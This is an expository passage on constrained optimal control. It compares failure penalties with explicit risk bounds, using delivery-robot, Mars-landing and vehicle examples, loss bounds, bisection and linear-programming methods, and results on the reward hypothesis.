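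Memory can replace randomness in this task. An agent that repeats the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂ also spends a third of its time in each region, but it has to remember whether it has already stayed once. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a more general form of memory. Their agent learns a good policy for every combination of weights, then keeps adjusting the weights while it operates. A region's weight rises while the agent spends too little time there and falls once it has spent enough. In a simulation with 1,000 stretches of ten steps each, the agent switched between policies that would each have broken the requirements on its own, and it spent an average of a third of its time in R₁.

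They prove that, under mild conditions, such an agent meets the requirements in the long run with probability 1 and earns close to the best possible return. However, the guarantee relies on the agent being able to make up later for time it has missed, and a robot that has crashed cannot do that in the same run. A bound on final failure therefore requires averaging across runs.

### Whether another reward could express the bound

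All these examples add a fixed penalty or fixed weights to an existing reward. Letting the reward depend on the state and action in any other way does not help as long as the states and actions stay the same, because every such reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic. If every solution of the bounded-risk problem is randomized, that deterministic policy is not a solution, so the reward does not express the bound. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that stationary rewards, which depend on the state and action but not on time, cannot formulate a wider class of problems that includes constrained ones.

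Szepesvári's own example shows another obstacle. Each run starts on the left or the right, and only the first step counts. There are two rewards, and the controller must maximise the first while keeping the average of the second from being negative. Runs that start on the right always earn 1 on both. In runs that start on the left, the controller can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. If 80 per cent of runs start on the left, the best controller moves right in a quarter of those runs. If 60 per cent do, it moves right in two thirds of them. But a single ordinary reward has policies that are optimal for every mix of starting states, so it cannot make the best action on the left depend on how many runs start on the right.

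These arguments no longer apply if the state can be changed. The designer of the delivery robot could add a coin flip to the starting state, with a 4/9 chance of heads, and reward the robot for taking the fast route after heads and the careful route after tails. This reward has a single optimal policy, which solves the problem at η = 0.05. But the designer must solve the problem before writing the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is simply a desired policy, the question of whether a reward can express it becomes trivial, because every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward.

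Skalse and Abate therefore set a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly. Their reason is that software rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so the reward must also rank the better of two imperfect policies higher. Their ranking for a constrained task puts policies that meet the constraint above those that do not. It orders the first group by return and the second by how close each policy comes to meeting the constraint.

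For the delivery robot with η = 0.05, the middle route should then rank above the careful one, which requires a penalty below 75. The sheltered route should also rank above the fast one, but that requires a penalty above 90, so no penalty produces both rankings. Skalse and Abate prove that if any reward on the same states and actions reproduces such a ranking, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. They conclude that no single reward can rank policies for a constrained task, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy meets.

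One of their exceptions needs correcting. They say that if the threshold is at or beyond the best attainable level, no policy meets the constraint and the ranking depends on risk alone. But hard avoidance puts the threshold exactly at the best attainable level, and policies with zero risk meet it and still rank by return. If their returns differ, no reward reproduces the full ranking, even though a large penalty makes the right policies optimal. Requiring a reward to reproduce the full ranking therefore does not separate hard avoidance from a risk bound, whereas requiring it only to make the right policies optimal does.

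Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three types of task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ordering of behaviours and a partial ordering of trajectories. They prove that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward (one that depends only on the latest step) can capture. They also give efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that a reward with several components can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. According to Skalse and Abate, Miura's analysis also shows that constraints on several rewards are strictly more expressive than a single reward.

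### The axiom that a risk bound violates

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) express goals as preferences between probability distributions over histories, the records of what an agent observed and did. These preferences do not refer to any particular environment. The paper identifies exactly which of them a Markov reward can represent if the discount factor may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by the policies that achieve them, because they think this reduces the agent's task to carrying out a given policy, which requires too little intelligence.

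Such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth is roughly that putting the same step before two outcomes scales the difference in their value by a fixed factor, the discount.

A risk bound violates the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer A to B, you must also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same probabilities. In the delivery robot example with η = 0.05, let C be the sheltered route.

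| Plan | Risk | Expected reward | Within the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.01 | 2 | yes |
| Fast | 0.10 | 10 | no |
| Careful or sheltered, with probability 1/2 each | 0.005 | 1.5 | yes |
| Fast or sheltered, with probability 1/2 each | 0.05 | 5.5 | yes |

If all runs take the same route, the careful route is better than the fast one because the fast one breaks the risk bound. But if a coin flip sends half of all runs along the sheltered route, the fast route is better for the other half. The preference reverses even though both lotteries include the same chance of taking the sheltered route.

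Letting the reward depend on the entire history does not solve this. Bowling and colleagues show that such a reward exists whenever the preferences satisfy the four classical axioms, but a risk bound violates one of them, independence. The bound depends on the probability of failure across all possible runs, and a history records only one run.

Hard avoidance satisfies independence but violates continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a safe route that earns 2, B a safe route that earns 1, and C a crash. A lottery between A and C is worse than B if it has any chance of a crash and better than B if it has none, so no lottery is exactly as good as B. No reward can therefore represent this preference over all conceivable lotteries, but in a particular finite system a large enough penalty still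 leads to the right choices. A violation of independence has no such remedy, because the four routes alone are enough to produce one.

A defender of the reward hypothesis could reply that a preference that violates independence is not a sensible goal. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axiom's appeal with an example. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that yields an apple or chocolate to one that yields a banana or chocolate. Similarly, the defender might say, the best route on a given run should not depend on what the robot would have done had a coin landed differently. A designer who knows how much return avoiding a failure is worth can express that as a penalty and does not need a bound.

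This reply is strong when the designer is free to choose the goal, but weaker when a regulator or customer limits the share of all runs that may fail. Other runs then matter because they count towards the same limit, and the designer must meet the requirement even if it violates an axiom.

The wider debate is about whether reward is a good foundation for artificial intelligence at all. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that reward maximisation can account for intelligence. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley responded from a multi-objective perspective. Skalse and Abate contrast their own mathematical results with the related paper by Vamplew and colleagues, which they describe as relying on qualitative arguments and biological evidence.

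Szepesvári distinguishes two readings of the reward hypothesis. The narrow reading is that a single reward suffices for every problem, and constrained problems count directly against it. Under the practical reading, researchers will make the fastest progress by concentrating on problems with a single reward. Szepesvári finds some support for the practical reading even in constrained problems, because an algorithm can handle them by improving the policy under a weighted sum of rewards while repeatedly readjusting the weights.

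## When a penalised-optimal controller gives up performance

A penalty that does not express a risk bound can still produce a controller that meets the bound. The delivery robot's careful route, for example, has a risk of 0.01, well within a bound of 0.05. Such a controller is safe enough but may perform worse than the bound would have allowed.

In their closing discussion, Massiani and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that a failure penalty will harm the optimality of the resulting controller if noise leaves the invariance kernel empty. A short calculation gives an upper bound on this harm. A few examples show that an empty kernel does not always cause it and that it can also occur when the kernel is not empty.

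### The price of unused risk

Suppose that π is optimal under a penalty p and meets the bound η. Let π* be the best policy within the bound, so that it earns G*(η). Since π is optimal under the penalty,

G(π) − p · ρ(π) ≥ G(π*) − p · ρ(π*)

The risk of π* is at most η, so the right-hand side is at least G*(η) − pη. Rearranging gives

G*(η) − G(π) ≤ p · (η − ρ(π))

The loss is therefore at most the penalty times the unused risk. This holds for any dynamics, noise and number of states, provided the penalty and the bound apply to the same kind of risk. For example, it does not cover a penalty on discounted risk combined with a bound on ordinary risk.

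At p = 90, the delivery robot takes the careful route and leaves 0.04 of its permitted risk unused, so it loses at most 3.60. The best mixed policy earns 5.56 and the careful route earns 2, so the true loss is 3.56. The guarantee gets weaker as the penalty grows. At p = 1,000, the robot takes the sheltered route, and the upper bound on the loss is 50, while the true loss is 4.56.

Ono, Pavone and colleagues prove a version of this bound in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (2014) and apply it to a simulated Mars landing. The lander must avoid steep slopes and rocks on a map of real Martian terrain with four million grid cells. The cost is the distance the rover must drive after landing to visit a set of science targets. Their algorithm searches for a penalty that brings the risk within the allowed limit.

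| Risk bound | Penalty (metres) | Risk of the controller | Expected drive | Loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.016% | 644.82 m | 0.67 m |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 0.005 m |

In the middle row, the controller uses less than a sixth of the risk it is allowed. When the penalty passes about 800, the best landing point jumps from one science target to another with fewer obstacles around it, and no penalty gives a risk close to 0.1 per cent. Yet the loss is at most 67 centimetres in a drive of 645 metres. A penalty of 801 metres per unit of probability is only 8 metres per percentage point, and the controller leaves less than a tenth of a percentage point unused. (Ono and colleagues measure the loss against the best controller under a slightly stricter constraint, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps.)

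Leaving much of the allowed risk unused is therefore harmless if using it would barely improve performance, but the delivery robot would have performed much better by taking more risk.

### Raising the penalty further

Let π be optimal under a penalty p, and π′ under a larger penalty p′. Each policy does at least as well as the other under its own penalty:

G(π) − p · ρ(π) ≥ G(π′) − p · ρ(π′)

G(π′) − p′ · ρ(π′) ≥ G(π) − p′ · ρ(π)

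Adding the two lines and cancelling the returns leaves

(p′ − p) · (ρ(π) − ρ(π′)) ≥ 0

so the risk of π′ is no higher than that of π. The first line then shows that the return of π′ is no higher either. Schmid and colleagues prove both facts for systems with continuous states and actions. Once a controller meets the bound, then, raising the penalty further can never improve its return and may reduce it. Under hard avoidance, by contrast, a designer could overshoot for free.

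A similar comparison shows where the process ends. Let ρ_min be the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, and π_min a policy that achieves it. Since π is at least as good as π_min under the penalty p,

ρ(π) − ρ_min ≤ (G(π) − G(π_min)) / p

If returns are bounded, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as p grows. Schmid and colleagues use this inequality to handle borderline cases in their algorithm, but it also implies that a very large penalty pushes the risk towards the lowest attainable level, whatever the reward. The bound η does not appear in the inequality, so a designer who picks an enormous penalty for safety will get much the same controller whether the customer tolerates a failure rate of 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

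*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) gives an idea of how much performance a controller can give up. In one of its simulations, a system has to reach a target without leaving a safe region, and it scores better if it stays near the centre on the way. A controller that only maximises the probability of success scores −3509, while one that trades this probability off against the score gets −1367.

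### When every policy carries some risk

If the delivery robot's sheltered route is closed, the invariance kernel is empty. Every remaining policy carries some risk, so hard avoidance is impossible.

The robot now takes the fast route if the penalty is below 88.9 and the careful route if it is above. The careful route earns 2, almost two thirds less than the 5.56 that the mixed policy earns within the bound of 0.05. A penalty below 88.9 doesn't help, because the robot then takes the fast route and breaks the bound. Massiani and colleagues expect this kind of harm.

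Space missions routinely face this situation. According to Ono and colleagues, the ground operators of NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers decided whether to correct the spacecraft's course before atmospheric entry by checking the probability of a safe landing against a threshold, which was 91 per cent for Spirit and 96 per cent for Opportunity. Even above the threshold, a controller with a very large failure penalty would keep using fuel, or accept a less interesting landing site, for any further gain in safety. Ono and colleagues mention penalties as an alternative to their own method, but object that the people responsible for a mission usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure.

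However, an empty kernel does not guarantee a loss of performance. If the delivery robot's bound is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the careful route is the best permitted policy, and any penalty above 88.9 makes the controller choose it. A penalty can also avoid any loss when the controller has a continuous choice. Suppose it picks a speed a between 0 and 0.9, earns a, and fails with probability 0.01 + a², so no speed is free of risk. Under a penalty of 10, the best speed is 0.05, with a risk of 0.0125, and no policy with that risk or less earns more. If the designer raises the penalty to 100, the best speed drops to 0.005. The return then falls by nine tenths, while the risk falls only from 0.0125 to about 0.0100.

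So the expectation is reasonable for designers who choose a penalty by rule of thumb, particularly if they err on the large side, but it does not hold for every penalty or every bound.

### When zero risk is possible but not required

When the sheltered route is open again, the robot can avoid failure altogether, so the guarantee that Massiani and colleagues prove for large enough penalties applies. The penalty can still reduce performance, because the guarantee concerns the best policy with zero risk. With any penalty above 100, the robot takes the sheltered route and earns 1, while it could still earn 5.56 under the risk bound of 0.05. The loss has grown from 3.56 to 4.56 because the route that is optimal under the penalty is now even safer and less rewarding.

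The large penalty enforces hard avoidance, as it is meant to, but the designer asked for something weaker. This difference matters because engineers often choose a bounded-risk constraint to avoid the performance loss that comes with perfect safety. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that strict constraint satisfaction may be infeasible or excessively conservative when there are disturbances. Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, add that accepting some possibility of failure often makes a controller less conservative, even if the extra probability is negligible in practice.

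A penalty of two million rules out the shortcut that gains 1 and fails one time in a million, but a bound of one in a thousand on the failure probability would allow it on every run.

An overcautious controller loses little performance when the safer route is only slightly longer. Ono and colleagues planned paths for a vehicle on 100 maps with randomly placed obstacles. The average path length was 82.6 under a risk bound of 1 per cent, 86.7 under 0.1 per cent and 87.2 under 0.01 per cent, so making the bound a hundred times stricter lengthened the path by about 6 per cent. On one of their example maps, the vehicle goes through a narrow gap between obstacles when it is allowed a 10 per cent chance of failure, and through a wider gap when it is allowed a 1 per cent chance.

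### One penalty for several starting points

A penalty that is exactly right for one starting point may be wrong for another. Suppose delivery robots leave from two depots, each with a slow and a fast route, and the risk must be at most 0.05 from either depot.

| Depot | Slow route | Fast route | Penalties that select the best permitted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | earns 6, risk 0.05 | earns 16, risk 0.15 | above 100 |
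| South | earns 4, risk 0 | earns 6, risk 0.05 | below 40 |

From the north depot, only the slow route meets the bound. The fast route returns 10 more but adds 0.10 to the risk, so the robot takes the slow route only if the penalty exceeds 10/0.10 = 100. From the south depot, both routes meet the bound and the fast one is better, but the robot takes it only if the penalty is below 2/0.05 = 40. No single penalty therefore gives the right route at both depots. At p = 70, the northern robots take the fast route and fail three times as often as they should, while the southern robots take the slow route and give up a third of their return.

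This conflict matters for the problem Massiani and colleagues state, because they require the bound to hold from every viable starting state. Hard avoidance has no such conflict when there are finitely many starting states and each has a finite threshold, because the designer can use a penalty above the largest threshold.

A single penalty is better suited to a bound on the average risk over all starts. If half of the robots leave from each depot and only their average risk must be at most 0.05, the best plan is to use the whole risk allowance in the north, where each percentage point of risk adds 1 to the return, compared with 0.4 in the south. The northern robots then take the fast route half of the time and the southern ones never do. The average return is 7.5, compared with 6 if the bound holds at each depot. A penalty produces this kind of plan because it gives risk the same weight everywhere.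 But the northern robots fail 10 per cent of the time, which their customers may not accept.

Patil and colleagues simulate a small robot that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle or the outer boundary. With a penalty of 0.05, the controller steers the robot towards the obstacle or the boundary from most of the safe region, because a crash ends the run and stops costs from building up. Near the target it behaves sensibly. With a penalty of 0.13, it steers firmly away from the boundary. They also map failure probability by starting position, and for a given controller it varies across the region.

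### Penalising every unsafe step

So far the penalty has applied once per failed run. If the system can recover from failure, or can stay in the failure set for a while, the designer might instead subtract p at every unsafe step. This simplifies the computation, because the controller no longer needs a flag that records whether the run has already failed. But the total penalty then depends on how many unsafe steps a run contains, not only on whether it fails.

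The justification for this approach is Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For a mission of N steps,

P(xₖ is in F for some k ≤ N) ≤ Σ P(xₖ is in F)

The right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on that number also limits the mission's risk. Some engineers use the inequality to give each step its own risk allowance, as in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026). Ono and colleagues instead limit the whole sum and search for the right penalty per unsafe step.

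If the penalty p applies at every unsafe step, the objective is G minus p times the expected number of unsafe steps, which can favour the riskier policy. Schmid and colleagues compare two three-step policies with risks of 10 and 20 per cent. A one-time penalty lowers their objectives by 0.1p and 0.2p respectively, but a per-step penalty lowers them by 0.3p and 0.2p, because the first policy stays unsafe for all three steps when it fails. If their returns are equal, even a very large per-step penalty therefore selects the policy with the 20 per cent risk.

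Raising a per-step penalty can even increase the risk. Suppose the policy with the 10 per cent risk earns 0.05 more than the policy with the 20 per cent risk. The first is then optimal if p is below 0.5, and the second if p is above 0.5. These two policies, which come from Schmid and colleagues, show that the probability of staying safe doesn't change monotonically with the penalty in general. Schmid and colleagues remark, when they introduce their first experiment, that it does for both methods, which may be true for the vehicle in that experiment.

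Schmid and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and is disturbed by noise, while the controller sets its heading. The cost at each step is the vehicle's squared distance from the origin. They tuned each penalty until the vehicle stayed safe with probability 0.9, which required a one-time penalty of 12,645 or a per-step penalty of 8,205. In 150 simulations, the average cost was 7,260 with the one-time penalty and 7,580 with the per-step penalty. Under the per-step penalty, the vehicle hurries out of the unsafe area whenever it enters, while under the one-time penalty it carries on through, because staying there adds no further penalty.

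They then moved the unsafe area to the middle of the map, where the cost is lowest, and also tried both penalties on their fishery example.

| Task | Required probability of staying safe | One-time penalty | Per-step penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, unsafe area in the middle | 0.6 | cost 4122 | cost 5822 |
| Vehicle, unsafe area in the middle | 0.1 | cost 1522 | cost 4113 |
| Fishery | 0.75 | catch 130.13 | catch 121.69 |

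The vehicle results in this table combine two sources of loss. The method of Ono and colleagues selects policies with a per-step penalty and judges whether they are safe enough by the expected number of unsafe steps, which overstates their risk. Schmid and colleagues separate the two sources for a required safety of 0.1. Keeping the per-step penalty but judging policies by their true risk gives a cost of 3330. About 1800 of the total excess of 2591 therefore comes from penalising the wrong quantity, and the rest comes from overestimating the risk. For the fishery, Schmid and colleagues used the true risk with both penalties.

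With the one-time penalty, the fishery catches more fish early on and takes whatever remains if the stock gets into serious trouble. With the per-step penalty, it protects the stock until near the end and then deliberately crashes it. So part of the one-time penalty's advantage comes from exploiting runs that have failed or are about to fail. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, consider such gains meaningless when failure is catastrophic. For example, the battery charge a drone has saved doesn't matter if it crashes.

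The gap between the two penalties is usually much smaller when the permitted risk is low. Ono and colleagues cite a result that the error in Boole's inequality is of order η² if failures at different steps are independent. For 50 independent steps, the mission's true risk is about 9.5 per cent if the step risks add up to 10 per cent, and about 0.995 per cent if they add up to 1 per cent. Ono and colleagues also measured the error on one of their path-planning maps.

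| Risk bound | Runs that failed in simulation | Expected number of unsafe steps per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05% | 8.70 |
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09 |

The controller stays below the bound partly because its risk jumps as the penalty changes, and partly because the expected number of unsafe steps exceeds the risk. Both effects are modest here, but the failure rate of 0.06 per cent is imprecise because it comes from only about six failures in 10,000 simulations.

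The argument for independent failures does not hold for a system that tends to stay unsafe once it has failed. If each failed run has ten unsafe steps on average, the expected number of unsafe steps is ten times the risk, however small the risk is. A controller that must keep this number below 0.01 must then fail in fewer than one run in a thousand. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) likewise attributes the conservatism of Boole's inequality to its neglect of correlations.

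A designer can avoid the problem by ending the run at the first failure, if failure is final, or by adding the flag for past failure. Patil and colleagues end the run and apply the penalty when the system leaves the safe region.

### When a penalty costs no performance

The loss bound p · (η − ρ) is zero when the controller's risk ρ equals the allowed risk η. In the simplest case, hard avoidance, η is 0, so a penalised-optimal policy that meets the requirement has no unused risk and loses no performance, however large p is. In a system with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty also causes no loss if the designer sets η to the lowest attainable risk. For hard avoidance in such a system, even a per-step penalty works, because the expected number of unsafe steps is zero exactly when the risk is zero.

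A penalty is also harmless if safety and performance don't conflict. If some policy has both the highest return and the lowest risk, it is optimal under every penalty. The satellite that earns a reward only at its balance point nearly meets this condition, because it cannot collect the reward if it crashes first.

A penalised-optimal controller can give up performance even when the policy with the highest return meets the bound. Under a bound of 0.20, the delivery robot is allowed to take the fast route every time, and without a penalty it would. A penalty above 88.9 makes it switch to the careful route, which lowers its return by 8 even though the bound does not require the switch.

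For a bound strictly between these extremes, the penalty has to be tuned. Patil and colleagues give conditions under which tuning works without randomisation. The noise must enter the system through the same channels as the control, and the objective must weight control less heavily in directions with more noise. Each penalty then has a single optimal policy. They also assume that some policy has a risk strictly below the bound, and that the risk of the optimal policy changes continuously with the penalty. As the penalty rises from zero, the risk therefore falls until it equals the bound, and the policy at that point is the best one permitted. If the risk is already within the bound at zero, no penalty is needed.

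The paper does not prove the continuity assumption, but conjectures that it holds under mild conditions. The assumption fails for the Mars lander, whose risk jumps when the best landing point moves from one science target to another. In the paper's own simulations of a small robot and a car, the required penalty falls as the permitted risk rises, so a penalty tuned for one bound is higher than a looser one requires.

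## Solving the bounded-risk problem by tuning and mixing penalties

For most risk bounds, a single penalty can at best make a policy that is too risky and one that is too cautious score equally well. The designer can still use penalties to solve the bounded-risk problem by finding the penalty at which the two policies tie, then having the controller choose between them at random. Schmid and colleagues give an algorithm that does this, with a limit on how far the result can be from the optimum.

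### Bracketing the penalty

The algorithm begins by solving two dynamic programming problems. The first gives the safest policy, which has return G_safe and the lowest attainable risk, ρ_min. The second ignores risk and gives a policy with the highest attainable return, G_max. If ρ_min is above η, no policy meets the bound. If the policy that earns G_max has a risk of at most η, it is already the solution.

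In all other cases, the right penalty lies between 0 and

p_max = (G_max − G_safe) / (η − ρ_min)

The upper limit p_max is large enough to make the penalised-optimal policy meet the risk bound η. Under a penalty p, that policy's risk exceeds the lowest attainable risk ρ_min by at most its extra return over the safest policy, divided by p. The extra return is at most G_max − G_safe, so at p_max the excess risk is at most η − ρ_min.

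If η equals ρ_min, as under hard avoidance, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no upper limit. In that case, Schmid and colleagues use a very large penalty. They also use a very small penalty to favour safer policies when several earn the highest return.

### Bisection and mixing

The risk of a penalised-optimal policy never rises as the penalty grows, so the algorithm can close in on the right value by bisection:

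1. Solve the penalised problem at the midpoint of the bracket by dynamic programming, with the flag for past failure in the state, and compute the risk of the resulting policy.
2. If the risk is above η, move the lower end of the bracket to the midpoint. Otherwise, move the upper end there.
3. Repeat until the bracket is narrow enough, then mix the policies found at its two ends.

A run is penalized for failure only once, so the best way to continue after a failure doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. The computer works out that part of the policy once and reuses it in every round.

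Let ρ₁ be the risk of the cautious policy, found at the upper end p_high, and ρ₂ the risk of the bolder one, found at the lower end p_low. The controller draws the bolder policy with probability q = (η − ρ₁)/(ρ₂ − ρ₁), as in any mixture with a risk of exactly η. The mixed policy then falls short of the best return G*(η) by at most

q(1 − q) · (p_high − p_low) · (ρ₂ − ρ₁)

A penalised-optimal policy within the bound loses at most the penalty times its unused risk, so the cautious policy loses at most p_high · (η − ρ₁). By the same reasoning, the bolder policy must earn at least p_low · (ρ₂ − η) more than G*(η), or it would not be optimal at p_low. Averaging the loss and the gain with weights 1 − q and q gives the formula.

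Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4 and the risks differ by at most 1, the error after M rounds is at most

(1/4) · p_max / 2ᴹ

so the guaranteed error halves with every round. Schmid and colleagues take both the initial bracket and this bound from Pfeiffer's *Two approaches to constrained stochastic optimal control problems* (2015), which treats constraints on the expected value of something that depends on the final state. Once the flag is part of the state, the probability of failure is a constraint of this kind.

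For the delivery robot with η = 0.05, the safest route earns 1 with no risk and the fast route earns 10, so p_max = (10 − 1)/0.05 = 180.

| Round | Penalty tried | Route found | New bracket | Reward of the mixture | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 and 180 | Fast and sheltered | 0 to 180 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 90 | Careful | 0 to 90 | 5.56 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 45 | Fast | 45 to 90 | 5.56 | 1.00 |
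| 3 | 67.5 | Fast | 67.5 to 90 | 5.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 78.75 | Fast | 78.75 to 90 | 5.56 | 0.25 |

The algorithm finds the optimal mixture after one round, which is to take the fast route with probability 4/9 and the careful route otherwise. The later rounds only tighten the guarantee, which falls below 0.01 after nine rounds. We can confirm the answer more quickly in this example because the two routes tie at a penalty of 88.9 and no other route scores higher at that penalty.

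On the simulated vehicle with the unsafe area in the middle of its map, Schmid and colleagues required a safety probability of 0.6 and stopped when the guaranteed error fell below one millionth, which took 20 rounds. Under the simpler formula with the factor 1/4, the guaranteed error would still have been at least about 0.0015 by then, because the costs they report imply that p_max is at least 6,500. The sharper formula gives a smaller error because it also shrinks as the risks of the two policies get closer.

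If the designer forbids random choices, the algorithm can return the cautious policy alone, and the rule about unused risk limits the loss. But this may not be the best single policy. For the delivery robot, the algorithm returns the careful route, which earns 2, because the middle route is not optimal at any penalty.

### Linear programming

The search is unnecessary if the designer solves the linear programme over visit frequencies m(s, a), which includes the risk bound as a constraint. The delivery robot makes only one decision, so its visit frequencies are just the probabilities m₁ to m₄ of taking the four routes:

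maximise m₁ + 2m₂ + 5m₃ + 10m₄

subject to 0.01m₂ + 0.05m₃ + 0.10m₄ ≤ 0.05

where the probabilities are at least zero and add up to 1. The solution is m₂ = 5/9 and m₄ = 4/9, the same mixture as before.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with one unknown for each constraint of the first. Here the unknowns are a penalty p ≥ 0 for the risk bound and a number v for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1:

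minimise v + 0.05p

subject to v ≥ G − ρp for each route

The constraints force v to be at least the best penalised score at penalty p. The solution is p = 88.9 and v = 1.11, which gives v + 0.05p = 5.56. The dual programme therefore finds the exact penalty at which the tie occurs, whereas bisection only approaches it.

For missions with many steps, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, use the dual form, where the unknowns are the penalty and the value function at every state and time. Their first linear programme finds the right penalty but maximises only the value at the starting state, so its values elsewhere can be wrong and might lead a controller to choose bad actions. A second programme keeps the penalty fixed and corrects the values. Dynamic programming then finds the lowest-cost and the safest of the policies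 that tie at this penalty, and the controller mixes those two. The result is exactly optimal for finitely many states and actions.

They tested the method on a vehicle that chooses its speed and heading over 15 steps and is penalized for its speed. They divided the map into 11 × 11 cells and allowed 12 actions. The vehicle had to stay in a safe region, reach a target, or reach a target without entering an unsafe region, each with a required probability of success.

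| Task | Required success | Cheapest tied policy | Safest tied policy | Mixture | Success of the mixture off the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay safe | 90% | cost 3.63, success 90.00% | the same | cost 3.63 | 86.35% |
| Reach target | 60% | cost 10.45, success 51.72% | cost 13.57, success 64.04% | cost 12.55 | 55.81% |
| Reach target safely | 25% | cost 9.30, success 24.68% | cost 9.93, success 25.66% | cost 9.51 | 23.40% |

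In the first task, the safest policy succeeds 94.70 per cent of the time but has a cost of 11.87, and taking as much risk as the bound permits reduces that cost by about two thirds. This task also needs no mixing.

The last column shows that "exactly optimal" applies only to the grid. When the vehicle moves continuously, the first controller fails 13.65 per cent of the time, although the bound is 10 per cent. Schmid and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this error for a related problem. The loss of safety is at most the product of the number of steps, the volume of the safe set, the width of a cell, and a constant that measures how quickly the transition probabilities change with the state. A designer can tighten the bound by this amount before solving the problem. If the tightened bound is too strict to meet, a finer grid helps, but halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells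 in two dimensions, and the number grows much faster in higher dimensions.

### When one tuned penalty is enough

Mixing is necessary only where the trade-off curve is straight. If the curve bends everywhere, a line with the slope set by a given penalty touches it at a single point, so all policies optimal under that penalty have the same risk and return. Schmid and colleagues note that the best mixed policy is then equivalent to a deterministic one.

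For example, the controller that earns a and fails with probability a² has the trade-off curve G*(η) = √η, which has no straight parts. At a penalty of 5, the best choice is a = 1/(2 × 5) = 0.1, with a risk of exactly 0.01. Mixing doesn't help, because a controller that varies a around an average of 0.1 has an average risk above 0.01. For any positive bound η below 1, the matching penalty is 1/(2√η). A penalty can therefore express every positive bound here, unlike for the delivery robot, but it can't express zero risk.

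The penalty still has to be accurate. If the designer sets it to 4.5 instead of 5, the risk rises to 0.0123, almost a quarter above the bound. At 5.5 the risk falls to 0.0083 and the controller loses 9 per cent of its return. The risk can be much more sensitive to the penalty than this. In a simulation by Schmid and colleagues (2026), a vehicle could either take a short cut through a narrow slit or drive around the obstacle. It reached its target safely in 47 per cent of runs at a penalty of 16, 64 per cent at 18 and 96 per cent at 20.

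### Diffusions with matched noise and control

It is hard to check in advance that a trade-off curve has no straight parts. The conditions that Patil and colleagues give avoid this check, because they rule out ties between different policies. They apply to diffusions, which are continuous-time systems in which Brownian motion supplies the noise. With a single control input u, the state follows

dx = (f(x) + b·u) dt + s·dw

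where f is the motion without control, b the strength of the control, s the size of the noise and dw a small random increment. The controller pays a cost that depends on the state, plus ½ru² for the control it uses. A run ends when the system leaves the safe region or when time is up, and a run that fails pays the penalty p.

With several inputs that each have their own noise source, the condition is that

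c = s²r / b²

has the same value for every input, and that no other noise acts on the system. The designer can often choose the control costs r to satisfy the first part. The second part is more restrictive. In a car whose driver controls acceleration and steering, for example, the noise may disturb the acceleration and the steering, but a gust of wind that shifts the car sideways violates the condition.

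The Bellman equation for such a system is a partial differential equation that contains the square of the value function's slope, which usually makes it hard to solve. When the condition holds, a change of variable removes the squared term. Let J(x) be the lowest expected cost from state x, and write J = −c · ln z. The equation for z is linear, and its only solution is

z(x) = E[ exp(−L/c) ]

where the average is over runs with no control at all, and L is the state cost of such a run plus p if it fails. Since z is unique, so is J, and the slope of J determines the best control at every state. Each penalty therefore has exactly one optimal policy.

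Pfeiffer, Tan and Zhou (2020), in *Duality and approximation of stochastic optimal control problems under expectation constraints*, establish strong duality for a wide class of continuous-time problems. Strong duality does not guarantee that tuning the penalty will meet the risk bound, because several policies may tie for optimal even at the right multiplier. If the optimal policy is unique, the designer can meet the bound by tuning alone under the further assumptions described earlier, chiefly that the risk changes continuously with the penalty.

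Patil and colleagues assume and conjecture this continuity without proving it, but their own method for estimating risk appears to provide a proof. It simulates uncontrolled runs and gives each a weight of exp(−L/c), because the optimal controller makes cheap runs more likely and expensive ones less so. The risk of the optimal policy is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the total weight of all runs. The penalty multiplies the weight of every failed run by exp(−p/c) and changes nothing else, so

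ρ(p) / (1 − ρ(p)) = K · exp(−p/c)

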